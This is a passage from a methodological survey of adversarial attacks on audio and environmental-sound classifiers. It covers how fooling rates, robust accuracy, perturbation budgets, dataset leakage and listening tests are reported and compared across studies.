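With a = 0.88 and F = 0.70, these give 26.4% and 73.6%. The label-change rate needs one more number, the share w of initially wrong clips whose label changes:

label-change rate = aF + (1 − a)w

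In the example, w is 90/120 = 0.75. Papers rarely give w, but it must be between 0 and 1, which puts the example's label-change rate between 61.6% and 73.6%. A reader who knows the clean accuracy can therefore convert exactly between F, the error rate and robust accuracy, and can narrow the label-change rate to a range of width 1 − a.

A perturbation sometimes corrects a classifier's mistake by accident. If 20 of the 90 clips had moved to the right label instead, the label-change rate would stay at 70.6%, but measured robust accuracy would rise to 28.4%. A real attacker would have left those 20 clips alone. Testers can avoid this increase by attacking only the clips that the classifier initially labels correctly and counting all the others as errors, which brings robust accuracy back to 26.4%.

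Some papers report a fall in accuracy instead, and the wording can be ambiguous. Esmaeilpour and colleagues write that attacks on waveform classifiers reduced performance by 30% on average. For a classifier that starts at 80%, this could mean a fall to 50% (30 percentage points) or to 56% (30 percent of 80). The fooling rate on correctly classified clips would be 37.5% in the first case and 30% in the second.

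More recent studies often avoid the problem by attacking only clips that were classified correctly beforehand. Tian, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, attacked 1,000 clips from UrbanSound8K that all twelve of their networks had labelled correctly. When every clip is classified correctly before the attack, the three fooling rates are equal. But this selection biases the sample, because clips that all twelve networks get right are presumably easy ones, further than usual from a boundary between classes. The fooling rate on them may therefore be lower than on all the clips that a single network gets right.

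Averages over several classifiers need the same care. Tian and colleagues report an average success rate of 46.5% for one version of their attack on six waveform networks. One of the six was the surrogate model used to make the perturbations, and the attack's success rate on it was 96.6%. Without the surrogate, the average is 36.5%, which better indicates what an attacker without access to the target network could expect.

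### The free ten percent in a targeted attack

A targeted success rate can include clips that the classifier already gave the target label before the attack. With ten equally common classes, a reasonably accurate classifier assigns any given label to about 10% of clips. If those clips are counted as successes, an attack that adds only silence has a targeted success rate of about 10%.

Let s be the reported rate and b the share of clips that carried the target label beforehand. If those clips keep the label, the success rate on the rest is

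(s − b) / (1 − b)

so 85% over all clips becomes (0.85 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 83%.

Abdoli and colleagues count all clips. Their better method reached targeted success rates between 85.4% and 97.1% on five networks, and the correction lowers these only to 83.8% and 96.8%. UrbanSound8K's classes differ in size, but this does not matter here because each rate is an average over all ten targets. Every clip has exactly one label before the attack, so the ten values of b add up to 100% and average exactly 10%. For a single target, b can be well above or below 10%.

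The correction changes the conclusion when success rates are low. The same study tested targeted perturbations made for each of five networks on the other four, giving 20 pairs per method. For the better method, nine of the 20 success rates were between 9.9% and 11.9%. After correction, these nine fall to between zero and about 2%, so in those pairs the perturbation hardly pushed the second network toward the target class.

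Researchers can also remove the baseline in advance by never targeting a label the clip already has. Subramanian and colleagues picked six instrument classes and perturbed each clip towards the other five. In the two 2020 studies by Esmaeilpour's group at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) in Montréal, the researchers drew a wrong label at random for each clip. *SirenAttack* made nine targeted versions of each file, apparently leaving out the file's own label. For an untargeted attack, the natural baseline is random noise of the same loudness, which changed 21% of labels in Subramanian and colleagues' test.

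The success rate is not enough for recordings with several overlapping sounds, so *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* also measures Editing Precision, which falls when an attack changes labels it should have left alone.

### When the "fooling rate" is an area under a curve

The two ÉTS papers, which contain some of the most extensive tests on environmental sounds, report attack success as an "AUC" score. Esmaeilpour and colleagues say they use this score, the area under the ROC curve, to measure average fooling rates. That choice is puzzling, because ROC area does not measure a fooling rate.

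A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes how well a score separates two groups, such as recordings with a siren (the positives) and recordings without one (the negatives). A detector gives each recording a score and counts anything above a threshold as a siren. Lowering the threshold catches more real sirens but also causes more false alarms, and the ROC curve plots the rate of sirens caught against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half.

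Suppose three sirens score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two other sounds score 0.5 and 0.3. The siren scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a siren and another sound, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and one that scores at random has an area of 0.5.

An area of 0.5 therefore normally means that the score contains no information about the groups, whereas a fooling rate of 0.5 means that the attack worked on half the clips. Neither number can be calculated from the other. Halving every score in the example leaves the ranking and the area unchanged, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss all three sirens.

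Computing an ROC area requires a choice of positives, negatives and score, and neither ÉTS paper defines any of them. The positives may be attacked spectrograms and the negatives clean ones, in which case the area would measure how well some detector tells them apart. The score may be the classifier's probability for the attacker's label. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues refer to an area under the curve "of the attack success", which suggests a curve of success rate against budget. An area of 0.5 under that curve would mean an average success rate of 50% over the budgets tried, so it would depend on the range of budgets. The numbers could also be mislabelled fooling rates, since both papers discuss them as if they were fooling rates.

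Whether scores are fooling rates or ROC areas matters most in an experiment where Alfonso Sallo and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations of limited size. They report 48 scores, for six networks, four kinds of spectrogram and two datasets, and all 48 fall between 49% and 59%. If these are fooling rates, the attacks still fooled the defended networks about half the time, but if they are ROC areas, the attacks had almost no effect. Chance-level ROC areas would look much like this, while it would be a bit of a coincidence for fooling rates to cluster just above 50% on both a 10-class and a 50-class dataset. This evidence is suggestive at best, so it is safer not to draw any fooling rate from these scores.

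The researchers' choices partly determined the score. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues required every attack to pass a threshold of 0.9. Esmaeilpour and colleagues put no upper limit on the perturbation size in three of their six attacks, and 161 of the 162 scores in their three main tables are above 0.9.

The effort needed to reach those scores varied far more. On UrbanSound8K, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 2,791 gradient computations to score 0.97 against a network trained on MFCCs, and 4,684 to score 0.93 against one trained on wavelet spectrograms. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues likewise compare the perturbation sizes needed before and after adversarial training, which is the more useful result of their paper. Gradient counts can't be used to compare FGSM attacks, because FGSM always computes exactly one gradient. The relevant measure for FGSM is perturbation size, which Esmaeilpour and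 colleagues' tables omit.

### How many clips are enough?

A fooling rate measured on a sample of clips carries sampling error. For a rate p on n independent clips, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula breaks down when an attack succeeds every time, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Wilson's version of the interval handles that case. It gives these ranges for the sample sizes in four experiments:

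| Clips | Experiment | Observed 50% | Observed 85% | Observed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Subramanian and colleagues, targeted | 34–66% | 70–93% | 90–100% |
| 246 | Subramanian and colleagues, untargeted | 44–56% | 80–89% | 98.5–100% |
| 874 | Abdoli and colleagues | 47–53% | 82–87% | 99.6–100% |
| 1,000 | Tian and colleagues | 47–53% | 83–87% | 99.6–100% |

With 36 clips, an observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate between 70% and 93%. Increasing the sample from 874 clips to 1,000 makes almost no difference to the uncertainty.

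Repeating attacks on the same clips adds less information than the totals suggest. Subramanian and colleagues ran each of their 36 clips against five targets on five networks, which makes 900 attempts per attack, but a cello recording that is easy to disguise will probably be easy in many of its 25 attempts. Each pair of instruments rests on only six recordings. Their untargeted figures pool 246 clips over five networks in the same way, giving 1,230 attempts. (The reported 99.99% for DeepFool must be a slip, since a single failure in 1,230 already brings the rate down to 99.92%, and their results for the separate networks include one failure.)

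Comparing two attacks requires a statistical test of the difference between their fooling rates. Abdoli and colleagues use a standard test for two proportions and call all their differences significant. Their closest comparison, 83.8% against 86.5%, gives a test statistic of 1.587. This counts as significant only because they use a threshold of 1.58, which corresponds to a one-sided level of 5.7%, instead of the usual 1.645 for 5%. That comparison is better treated as a tie, though most of the other differences in their study are far too large to be due to chance.

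Their test also treats the two sets of clips as unrelated, although both attacks were run on the same 874 clips. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 850 of 1,000 clips and attack B fools it on 870 of the same clips. The test for unrelated samples gives a statistic of about 1.3, which is weak evidence that B is better. But if both attacks succeed on 830 of the clips, then B alone succeeds on 40 and A alone on 20. McNemar's test, which uses only those 60 clips, gives (40 − 20)/√60, or about 2.6, which is fairly strong evidence that B is better. Readers can't run this test if a paper publishes only the two percentages.

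These intervals don't account for variation from retraining the network or restarting the attack from other random points. Either could change the rate by more than the sampling error, and measuring that change requires repeated runs.

### One recording on both sides of the split

All of this assumes that the test clips are new to the classifier. That assumption fails easily on UrbanSound8K because the dataset's makers cut longer recordings into clips that overlap by half, as Guzhov, Raue and colleagues explain in *ESResNet* (2020). The makers also sorted the clips into ten groups, called folds, that keep clips from one recording together. A researcher who trains on nine folds, tests on the tenth and rotates through all ten never tests a network on audio that overlaps with its training clips. Salamon and Bello, two of the makers, used this method in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and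 Data Augmentation for Environmental Sound Classification* (2016).

A random split removes that protection. A clip from the middle of a recording shares half its sound with the previous clip and half with the next. If 80% of clips are randomly assigned to training, the chance that at least one of these two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

Guzhov and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by testing three networks both ways:

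| Network | Official folds | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| ESResNet, their own best version | 85.4% | 98.8% |
| TFNet, as they re-ran it | 78.5% | 96.7% |
| LMCNet, as they rebuilt it | 74.0% | 94.0% |

Other datasets have the same weakness. *UniqueShip* (2026) re-split two datasets of underwater ship noise so that no vessel appeared in both the training and test sets. The F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 on the other.

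Abdoli and colleagues almost certainly used a random split of UrbanSound8K in their attack study. They report an 80/10/10 division and mention no folds, and their 874 test clips are a tenth of the dataset's 8,732, rounded up. Two of their five target networks come from an earlier paper by three of the same authors, and Guzhov and colleagues list that paper's result among those from unofficial splits.

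The ÉTS papers describe a 70/30 split, again without mentioning the official folds. Both groups also made four pitch-shifted copies of every clip. If they made the copies before splitting the data, as the order of their descriptions suggests, nearly every test clip had another version of itself in the training set. One of Esmaeilpour and colleagues' networks reached 94.7%, while the best official-fold result in Guzhov and colleagues' survey of the same year was 85.4%. Both groups also drew the clips they attacked from the entire dataset, so many of those clips had been used for training.

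ESC-50 also has official folds, which Piczak arranged so that fragments of one source file stay in the same fold. Subramanian and colleagues don't say whether their 246 clips came from the training or the test part of FSDKaggle2018. Their networks correctly classified 97% to 99% of the training clips and 81% to 90% of the test clips.

The effect of leakage on a fooling rate is less clear than its effect on accuracy. Leakage certainly inflates robust accuracy. If an attack fools 70% of the clips a network classifies correctly, a network with 98.8% clean accuracy keeps 29.6%, and one with 85.4% keeps 25.6%. A network is also likely to be more confident about sounds that were partly present in its training data, which should make it harder to fool than it would be on new recordings. But leakage can also make an attack look more effective. Abdoli and colleagues computed their perturbations from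 1,000 training clips and tested them on the test clips, some of which probably shared sound with those 1,000. These two errors shift the fooling rate in opposite directions, and only a rerun on the official folds would show which is larger.

### What a report has to state

The simplest way to make an untargeted result comparable is to publish the five counts from the worked example: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to the same wrong label, wrong to another wrong label, and wrong to right. Every untargeted rate follows from them, and so does robust accuracy. A reader also needs to know:

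- how the researchers chose the clips, and whether they discarded any that the classifier first got wrong;
- for a targeted attack, how they chose the targets, and what share of clips carried the target label beforehand;
- which clips trained the classifier, and whether pieces of one recording fell on both sides;
- how many separate recordings lie behind the percentage, with an interval, and how much the result moves between runs;
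- for two attacks on the same clips, how many clips fell to only one of them;
- the computing budget, including restarts;
- the perturbation budget, with its norm or SNR, the scale of the values, and whether it applies to the waveform or the spectrogram.

Two rates are directly comparable only if both budgets match.

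## How does the size limit on the perturbation affect the fooling rate?

A larger size limit can only help the attacker, because every perturbation allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. How much it helps depends on how loud the clip is and how thoroughly the attacker searches for a perturbation. The unit used for the limit also matters, because a limit that keeps the perturbation faint in one recording can allow it to be as loud as the recording itself in another.

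### Converting between the units

Studies of sound classifiers give the size of a perturbation as the largest change to any sample, as a Euclidean length, as an SNR, or as a peak loudness relative to the clip. Converting between these units usually requires the clip's own loudness. The usual measure is the root mean square (RMS): square every sample, average the squares and take the root. For a clip x of n samples,

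RMS(x) = ‖x‖₂ / √n

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖r‖₂) = 20 log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(r))

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines the SNR using a ratio of lengths, as here. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* uses 10 times the logarithm of the ratio of summed squares, which gives the same result because squaring a ratio doubles its logarithm.

If the attacker may change each sample by at most ε, the RMS of the perturbation can't exceed ε either, so

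SNR ≥ 20 log₁₀(RMS(x) / ε)

An FGSM attack on the waveform changes nearly every sample by the full ε, so its SNR is almost exactly the minimum that ε allows. Uniform random noise between −ε and ε has an RMS of ε/√3, so it is 4.8 dB quieter than the FGSM perturbation.

| Largest sample change | Lowest SNR, clip with RMS 0.1 | Lowest SNR, clip with RMS 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40 dB | 20 dB |
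| 0.005 | 26 dB | 6 dB |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 0 dB |
| 0.025 | 12 dB | −8 dB |
| 0.12 | −2 dB | −22 dB |

A limit of 0.01 keeps the perturbation at least 20 dB below a clip with an RMS of 0.1, but allows it to be as loud as a clip with an RMS of 0.01. A tenfold difference in RMS is not unusual, because in open air a siren ten times as far from the microphone arrives with roughly a tenth of the amplitude. Bhattacharya and colleagues used the 0.01 limit on UrbanSound8K and reported no SNR, so their fooling rates could come from faint perturbations, loud ones or a mixture.

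An SNR limit only loosely restricts the largest change to any one sample. On a clip with an RMS of 0.1, a perturbation at 20 dB SNR changes each sample by 0.01 if the attacker spreads it evenly, but an uneven perturbation can have much higher peaks. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, held perturbations at 20 dB and found average peaks between 0.034 and 0.063, depending on the speech collections.

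The remaining unit compares peaks:

relative peak loudness = 20 log₁₀(max|r| / max|x|)

A lower relative peak loudness means a quieter perturbation, the reverse of SNR. A limit of 0.01 on a clip that peaks at 1 gives −40 dB or less. Abdoli and colleagues report both measures for their environmental sound classifiers. One of their attacks always reached its limit of 0.12 per sample, so its average relative peak loudness was the same every time. That figure reflects the limit they chose and doesn't measure how loud the rest of the perturbation was.

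Some researchers scale the clips before attacking them. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) scales every speech clip to a peak amplitude of 1 and then applies limits from 0.0001 to 0.02, which cap the relative peak loudness at −80 to −34 dB. The SNR can still vary a great deal between clips with the same peak and limit. Suppose two five-second clips peak at 1 and the limit is 0.01. If one is an engine drone with an RMS of 0.5, its SNR is at least 34 dB. If the other is a gunshot that has the same RMS for a twentieth of a second and is followed by silence, its RMS over the whole clip is only 0.05, so its minimum SNR is 14 dB.

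### Silence, masking and what listeners notice

The SNR is a single figure for the whole clip, but a listener can notice a perturbation in one quiet moment. After a gunshot, for example, no other sound masks even a faint hiss. Subramanian and colleagues show a glockenspiel recording that ends in silence. The Carlini–Wagner attack added noise to the silent part, while DeepFool left it mostly clean.

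Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested how well the usual units predict what people hear. They attacked one-second spoken commands. Speech researchers conventionally accepted perturbations with a relative peak loudness below −32 dB, and about 90% or more of the attacked clips for each command met that standard. Vadillo and Santana then compared average loudness instead of peaks, separately for the voice and the background around it. Nearly all the perturbations still met the standard during the voice, but most failed in the background, where about half were less than 20 dB below the background sound.

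The listening page *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* has one clip that scores −30 dB on the standard measure and −13 dB on the page's own measure, and another that scores −35 dB and −8 dB. The second clip is therefore quieter than the first on the standard measure but louder on the page's measure.

Eighteen people took a listening test with these perturbations. Each heard a clean clip and its attacked version, then one of the two again, and had to say which one was repeated. Guessing would be right half the time. Listeners were right in 97.2% of trials with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones, and 55.6% with loud ones. Each figure comes from 36 trials, so the 95% interval for loud recordings runs from 38% to 72%, and some listeners may have heard a difference there too. SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning* reports that the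 published version of the study used 36 listeners.

The pattern is unsurprising once the size limit is converted to RMS. All the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, which is an RMS of about 0.0008 over 16,000 samples. A perturbation at this limit is 42 dB below a clip with an RMS of 0.1 but only 22 dB below one with an RMS of 0.01.

A relatively loud perturbation doesn't guarantee success, though. The dataset's "silence" clips contain only background noise. The perturbations were louder relative to these clips than to those of any other class, yet the most effective one fooled the network on just 19.5% of them, compared with 50% to 84% for the other classes. Vadillo and Santana suggest that a little extra noise rarely makes background noise resemble another class.

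Their perturbations also had to work on many clips at once, which requires them to be louder. When they first tried DeepFool on single clips, they judged the results clearly imperceptible. In *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (2020), perturbations at about 40 dB were likewise inaudible or sounded like a soft, high-pitched noise.

An attacker can also use a louder perturbation if the recording masks it. Masking occurs when a strong sound makes weaker sounds at nearby frequencies hard to hear, and psychoacoustic models estimate how much a recording can mask. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (2020), shaping the perturbation to fit under the masking threshold increased its energy, but listeners who compared 20 pairs of clips found it harder to hear. However, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial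 Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) applied masking to perturbations meant to survive playback in a room, and listeners still reported noise in 83% of cases, compared with 100% without masking and 6% for clean audio.

Frequency affects how audible a perturbation is, even without masking. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people to rate audibility from 1 to 7. A perturbation with nearly all its energy between 5 and 20 Hz, below the usual range of hearing, scored 1.33, close to the 1.17 for clean audio. The other perturbations, with budgets matched where possible, scored 3.75 or more. Ordinary headphones reproduce such low frequencies poorly, which may have reduced the 1.33 score, but the comparison shows that energy alone is not a reliable measure of audibility.

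Most of these listening tests used speech. Steady rain or traffic probably hides a hiss better than speech does, and a single bark followed by silence probably hides it worse. One SNR threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every class in an environmental sound dataset.

### Five classifiers under four attacks

The most detailed untargeted results from 2019 come from Subramanian and colleagues, who attacked five networks that other teams had entered in a sound-tagging challenge and released as open code. VGG13 is a plain convolutional network. CRNN adds a recurrent layer, which processes the sound in order, and GCNN adds gates that control which features pass from layer to layer. The other two are versions of DenseNet, a design in which layers pass on their inputs along with their outputs. Dense-mel takes log-mel spectrograms, and dense-wav takes the waveform. The researchers used 246 clips,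 six picked at random from each of the 41 classes in FSDKaggle2018, because attacking the whole dataset would have taken too long.

White noise and FGSM, both set to 20 dB, changed only 21% and 31% of labels. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack had no fixed limit:

| Network | DeepFool success | DeepFool mean SNR | Carlini–Wagner success | Carlini–Wagner mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 100% | 52.5 dB | 100% | 52.1 dB |
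| CRNN | 100% | 49.4 dB | 100% | 50.6 dB |
| GCNN | 100% | 51.0 dB | 100% | 51.3 dB |
| dense-mel | 99.6% | 55.4 dB | 99.6% | 55.7 dB |
| dense-wav | 100% | 41.8 dB | 98.0% | 45.6 dB |

Across the five networks, the signal-to-perturbation ratio averages 50.0 dB for DeepFool and 51.1 dB for Carlini–Wagner, well above the 41.8 and 46.2 dB in the paper's summary. At 50 dB, the perturbation's Euclidean length is about 0.3% of the recording's.

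Dense-wav stands out for the size of its perturbations. Relative to the recording, DeepFool's perturbations were typically 4.8 times as large for dense-wav as for dense-mel, and Carlini–Wagner's were 3.2 times as large. Subramanian and colleagues take the difference as a sign that waveform networks may be more robust, but the comparison involves only one pair of networks, and the size of the difference depends on the attack.

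A mean SNR is also hard to interpret without the success rate. Carlini–Wagner failed on five of the 246 clips for dense-wav, while DeepFool failed on none. If the mean SNR covers only successes, leaving out five difficult clips makes the Carlini–Wagner perturbations look quieter. The instrument study shows this effect directly. For each of four attacks, the researchers chose the quietest setting that fooled the classifier on at least 150 of 200 recordings, then the quietest that fooled it on at least 180. For all four, the average SNR was lower under the stricter requirement.

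### From an average to a curve

Even with a 100% success rate, a mean SNR of 50 dB doesn't determine the fooling rate at any particular limit. Suppose an attacker must keep the SNR at 40 dB or higher. If every clip needs a perturbation at 50 dB, the attacker fools the classifier on all of them. If half the clips need one at 30 dB and half need one at 70 dB, the mean is still 50 dB, but the attacker succeeds on only half.

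The full list of distances settles the matter. Say a smallest-change attack on ten clips, all labelled correctly at first, succeeds at these SNRs:

62, 58, 55, 53, 51, 49, 47, 44, 40 and 31 dB

To get the fooling rate at a limit, count the clips whose SNR is at or above it:

| Quietest SNR the attacker must keep | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| 60 dB | 10% |
| 50 dB | 50% |
| 40 dB | 90% |
| 30 dB | 100% |

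Plotting these rates against the size of the perturbation gives a success-against-budget curve, which usually has an S shape. The curve starts at zero if the test includes only clips that the classifier labels correctly. It rises fastest around the budgets where most clips cross a class boundary, then flattens as only the most resistant clips remain. A tester using a fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to repeat the attack at each limit to draw the same curve.

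A fooling rate measured at only one perturbation limit can give a misleading ranking of two classifiers. For example, an attack with a limit of 0.005 might fool classifier A on 20% of clips and classifier B on 35%, while at 0.02 it fools A on 95% and B on 70%. A study that tested only 0.005 would make A look safer, even though B is fooled less often at 0.02. Someone choosing between them needs both rates, along with some idea of how loud a perturbation the attacker could use without being noticed.

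A curve can also reveal a weak attack. The true share of vulnerable clips can't fall as the limit rises, so a dip in the measured success rate on a fixed set of clips means that the search missed perturbations it could have found. On a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, a limit of 1 lets the attacker set every sample to zero. The classifier then receives only silence and gives every clip the same label. On a test set with 50 equally common classes, that label is right for at most 2% of clips. If robust accuracy levels off at 20%, the search has failed on many clips that have a working perturbation.

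Combining attacks brings the measured curve closer to the true one. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) uses four attacks, one of them shaped by a model of hearing because an SNR limit doesn't guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible. It counts a clip as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The resulting robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. For example, if two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 clips, with 20 clips in common, either attack alone suggests a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool it on 60 clips, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

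### Changing only the frequency gains

Dettmer and colleagues drew curves of this kind for PaSST and for CNN14, a widely used convolutional network also pretrained on AudioSet. The attack applies a filter h that multiplies each mel band by a single gain throughout the recording, so it can't change individual samples or spectrogram points. The filter has 128 adjustable gains for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, compared with the 64,000 values in a 128-by-500 spectrogram.

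The search adapts PGD:

1. Set every gain to 1, which leaves the sound unchanged.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at every point of the spectrogram.
3. For each band, add up the signs of the gradient over all time frames, and move the gain in that direction.
4. Clip each gain to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
5. Stop if the label is wrong or the steps have run out, and otherwise repeat from step 2.

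If the gains act on amplitudes, a limit of 0.1 lets each band change by less than 1 dB, while a limit of 0.5 allows a cut of up to 6 dB or a boost of up to 3.5 dB. Unlike a limit on each sample, these limits scale with the sound, because a filter changes each band in proportion to its strength. The change is at most ε times the original, so the SNR measured on the spectrogram is at least 20 log₁₀(1/ε) dB, or 20 dB for a limit of 0.1, whether the clip is loud or quiet. The filter also leaves silence unchanged.

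Dettmer and colleagues trained five copies of each network on each of three datasets: ESC-50, spoken commands and musical instruments. They measured test accuracy at perturbation limits from 0 to 1. Accuracy dropped markedly even at small limits, and the attack was most successful on ESC-50. They attribute this partly to the dataset's small size, with only 1,200 clips for training. ESC-50 also had the widest confidence intervals, so the copies trained on it differed more from one another than those trained on the larger datasets.

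They also ran a random search over filters within the same limits, to separate the damage caused by filtering itself from the damage added by using the gradient. PGD did significantly better than random search in every combination of network and dataset except CNN14 on musical instruments. Its advantage should be smaller than for an attack that changes every spectrogram value, because the linear approximation limits the advantage to √n, which is about 11 for 128 gains and about 253 for 64,000 spectrogram values.

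At a limit of 1, the attacker can set every gain to zero and erase the spectrogram. The network then receives the same input for every clip, so its accuracy on ESC-50 can't exceed 2%. Neither search found this filter reliably. Dettmer and colleagues compare it to a needle in a haystack, because following the loss doesn't necessarily lead from a filter of ones to a filter of zeros. The measured accuracy at large limits is therefore higher than the true robust accuracy. It may also be too high at smaller limits, where there is no obvious solution to compare it with.

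They offer listening examples and say that filters with small limits are hard to notice, but they haven't run a listening test and leave one for future work. The filters also only roughly resemble the effect of a different microphone or room, because the attacker may set neighbouring bands to unrelated gains. Real microphones and rooms would presumably cover a much smaller part of the allowed range.

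### More curves from 2025 and 2026

Tian and colleagues varied the perturbation limit from 0.005 to 0.025 per sample on UrbanSound8K and found that higher limits gave higher success rates against both waveform and spectrogram networks. For a clip with an RMS of 0.1, that range corresponds to minimum SNRs from 26 down to 12 dB. Their main experiment used 0.01 as a compromise between success and audibility. At that limit, the attack succeeded on 96.6% and 89.8% of clips against the two networks whose gradients it used. Higher limits could raise those two rates only a little, so limits below 0.01 are more interesting for white-box attacks.

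Bird-sound classifiers have a similarly early collapse. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* includes PGD attacks at five limits. The researchers standardised the log-mel spectrograms before the attack, so a limit of 0.01 means a hundredth of a standard deviation and has no fixed equivalent in waveform units. They report a robustness score, which is 1 if the attack has no effect on performance and 0 if nothing is left. For their ConvNeXt network with ordinary training, the scores were:

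| Limit, in standard deviations | Attack on the labels | Attack on the internal representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | below 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | below 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | below 0.01 | 0.00 |

Both columns show results for the same network, with the same perturbation limits and number of steps. The first attack maximises the classification error, while the second pushes the network's internal representation of the sound as far as possible from the original. At a limit of 0.01, the network keeps almost none of its performance under the first attack, but a tester who ran only the second would conclude that it keeps more than half.

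Under the attack on the labels, nearly all of the drop happened between 0.001 and 0.01, where the study has no measurements, and the three largest limits added almost nothing to it. Limits that double each time, such as 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, would have located the drop much more precisely.

Fooling rates can also differ greatly between datasets at the same limit. Bhattacharya and colleagues fine-tuned CNN14 separately on UrbanSound8K and on ten-second recordings of urban scenes. With a limit of 0.01, FGSM had a fooling rate of 44.9% on UrbanSound8K and 84.0% on the scene recordings. The scene classifier was less accurate before the attack, at 76.7% compared with 86.2%. If the fooling rates include clips that were already misclassified, the rates on initially correct clips are about 36% for UrbanSound8K and 79% for the scenes, so the gap remains. The scene classifier may be more fragile,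 its longer clips may give the attack more samples to work with, or the scene recordings may be quieter. An SNR for each clip would help to separate these explanations.

### The computing budget is a separate limit

An attack with a large perturbation limit can still fail if it takes too few gradient steps. On the spoken-command task in the same study, where the target was an AST, FGSM reached a fooling rate of 8.9% with a limit of 0.01, while ten steps of PGD reached 45.7% with the same limit. The extra steps raised the time per clip from about 1 second to 2.5. On UrbanSound8K, ten steps took 1.2 seconds and gained only about five percentage points over FGSM, so the benefit of extra computation varies a great deal between tasks.

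The number of steps means little without the step size. Multiplying the two gives the furthest that a single sample or spectrogram value could travel if nothing held it back:

| Study | Limit ε | Steps | Step size | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 0.01 | 10 | ε | 10ε |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.01 | 10 | ε/5 | 2ε |
| *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* | 0.001 to 0.2 | 10 | ε/5 | 2ε |
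| *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 100 | ε/40 | 2.5ε |

An attack whose steps add up to 2ε can cross the allowed range from one edge to the other. If the steps add up to less than ε, an attack that starts from the clean clip can't reach either edge. A few big steps that add up to far more than the range make values jump between the edges without settling. The codec study takes a hundred small steps, which allows a finer search than ten large ones, but it uses no restarts.

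A fixed step size can distort the curve of fooling rate against perturbation limit. Tian and colleagues list a step of 0.002, but the algorithm in their paper sets the step by dividing the limit by the number of steps. If they used 0.002 throughout their sweep, ten steps could move a sample by at most 0.02, so raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.025 would have had no effect. The fooling rate would level off at 0.02 even if a larger perturbation could fool many more clips. The bird-sound and codec studies avoid this by scaling the step with the limit.

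The codec study also tests random noise at every limit. Noise needs no gradients, so its curve shows the success rate an attacker can reach without computation. Random search provides a similar baseline for the filters. A tester can then hold the limit fixed and plot the success rate against the number of steps. If the rate is still rising at the last step, the computing budget has limited the attack. If the rate has levelled off, the budget is less likely to be the constraint, though the search may be stuck.

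Attacks on different networks can be compared at equal steps or equal time. With equal time, an attack on a slow network takes fewer steps, and the network may look robust for that reason alone. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested both ways. In the main experiments, each model got roughly the same total time on the graphics card, so the number of steps differed. The researchers then repeated the attack with 5,000 steps for every model. The model that had looked more robust than two others still did, so the slower attack did not explain the difference.

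## How much harder is it to force a chosen label than any wrong label?

The smallest perturbation that forces a chosen label is at least as large as the smallest one that causes any error, and it is usually larger. In experiments on images, the perturbation was 2 to 10 dB larger for an average target than for the easiest target, and 5 to 17 dB larger for the hardest targets. There is little evidence for sound. The most detailed experiment on sound classifiers used 36 recordings of musical instruments, and one of its two tables of perturbation sizes is probably wrong.

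### The nearest wrong label

Let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier give a clip the label t. Every wrong label is a possible target, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted ones:

d_untargeted = min d_t, over all labels t other than the true label y

The two kinds of attack need equal perturbations only if the chosen label happens to be the nearest.

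Suppose a linear classifier gives a clip the scores siren 4, dog bark 3 and gun shot 1. Each class has its own list of weights, and the difference between the siren's list and each of the other two has Euclidean length 2. Moving the clip a distance of 1 in the best direction therefore closes a gap in scores by 2. Dog bark is 1 point behind and gun shot is 3 points behind, so the distances are

dog bark: 1 / 2 = 0.5

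gun shot: 3 / 2 = 1.5

On this clip, the untargeted attack needs a perturbation of size just over 0.5, and an attack aimed at "gun shot" needs one just over 1.5. A perturbation three times as large is 20 log₁₀(3), or 9.5 dB, louder. With a limit of 1.0, the untargeted attack succeeds and the targeted one fails.

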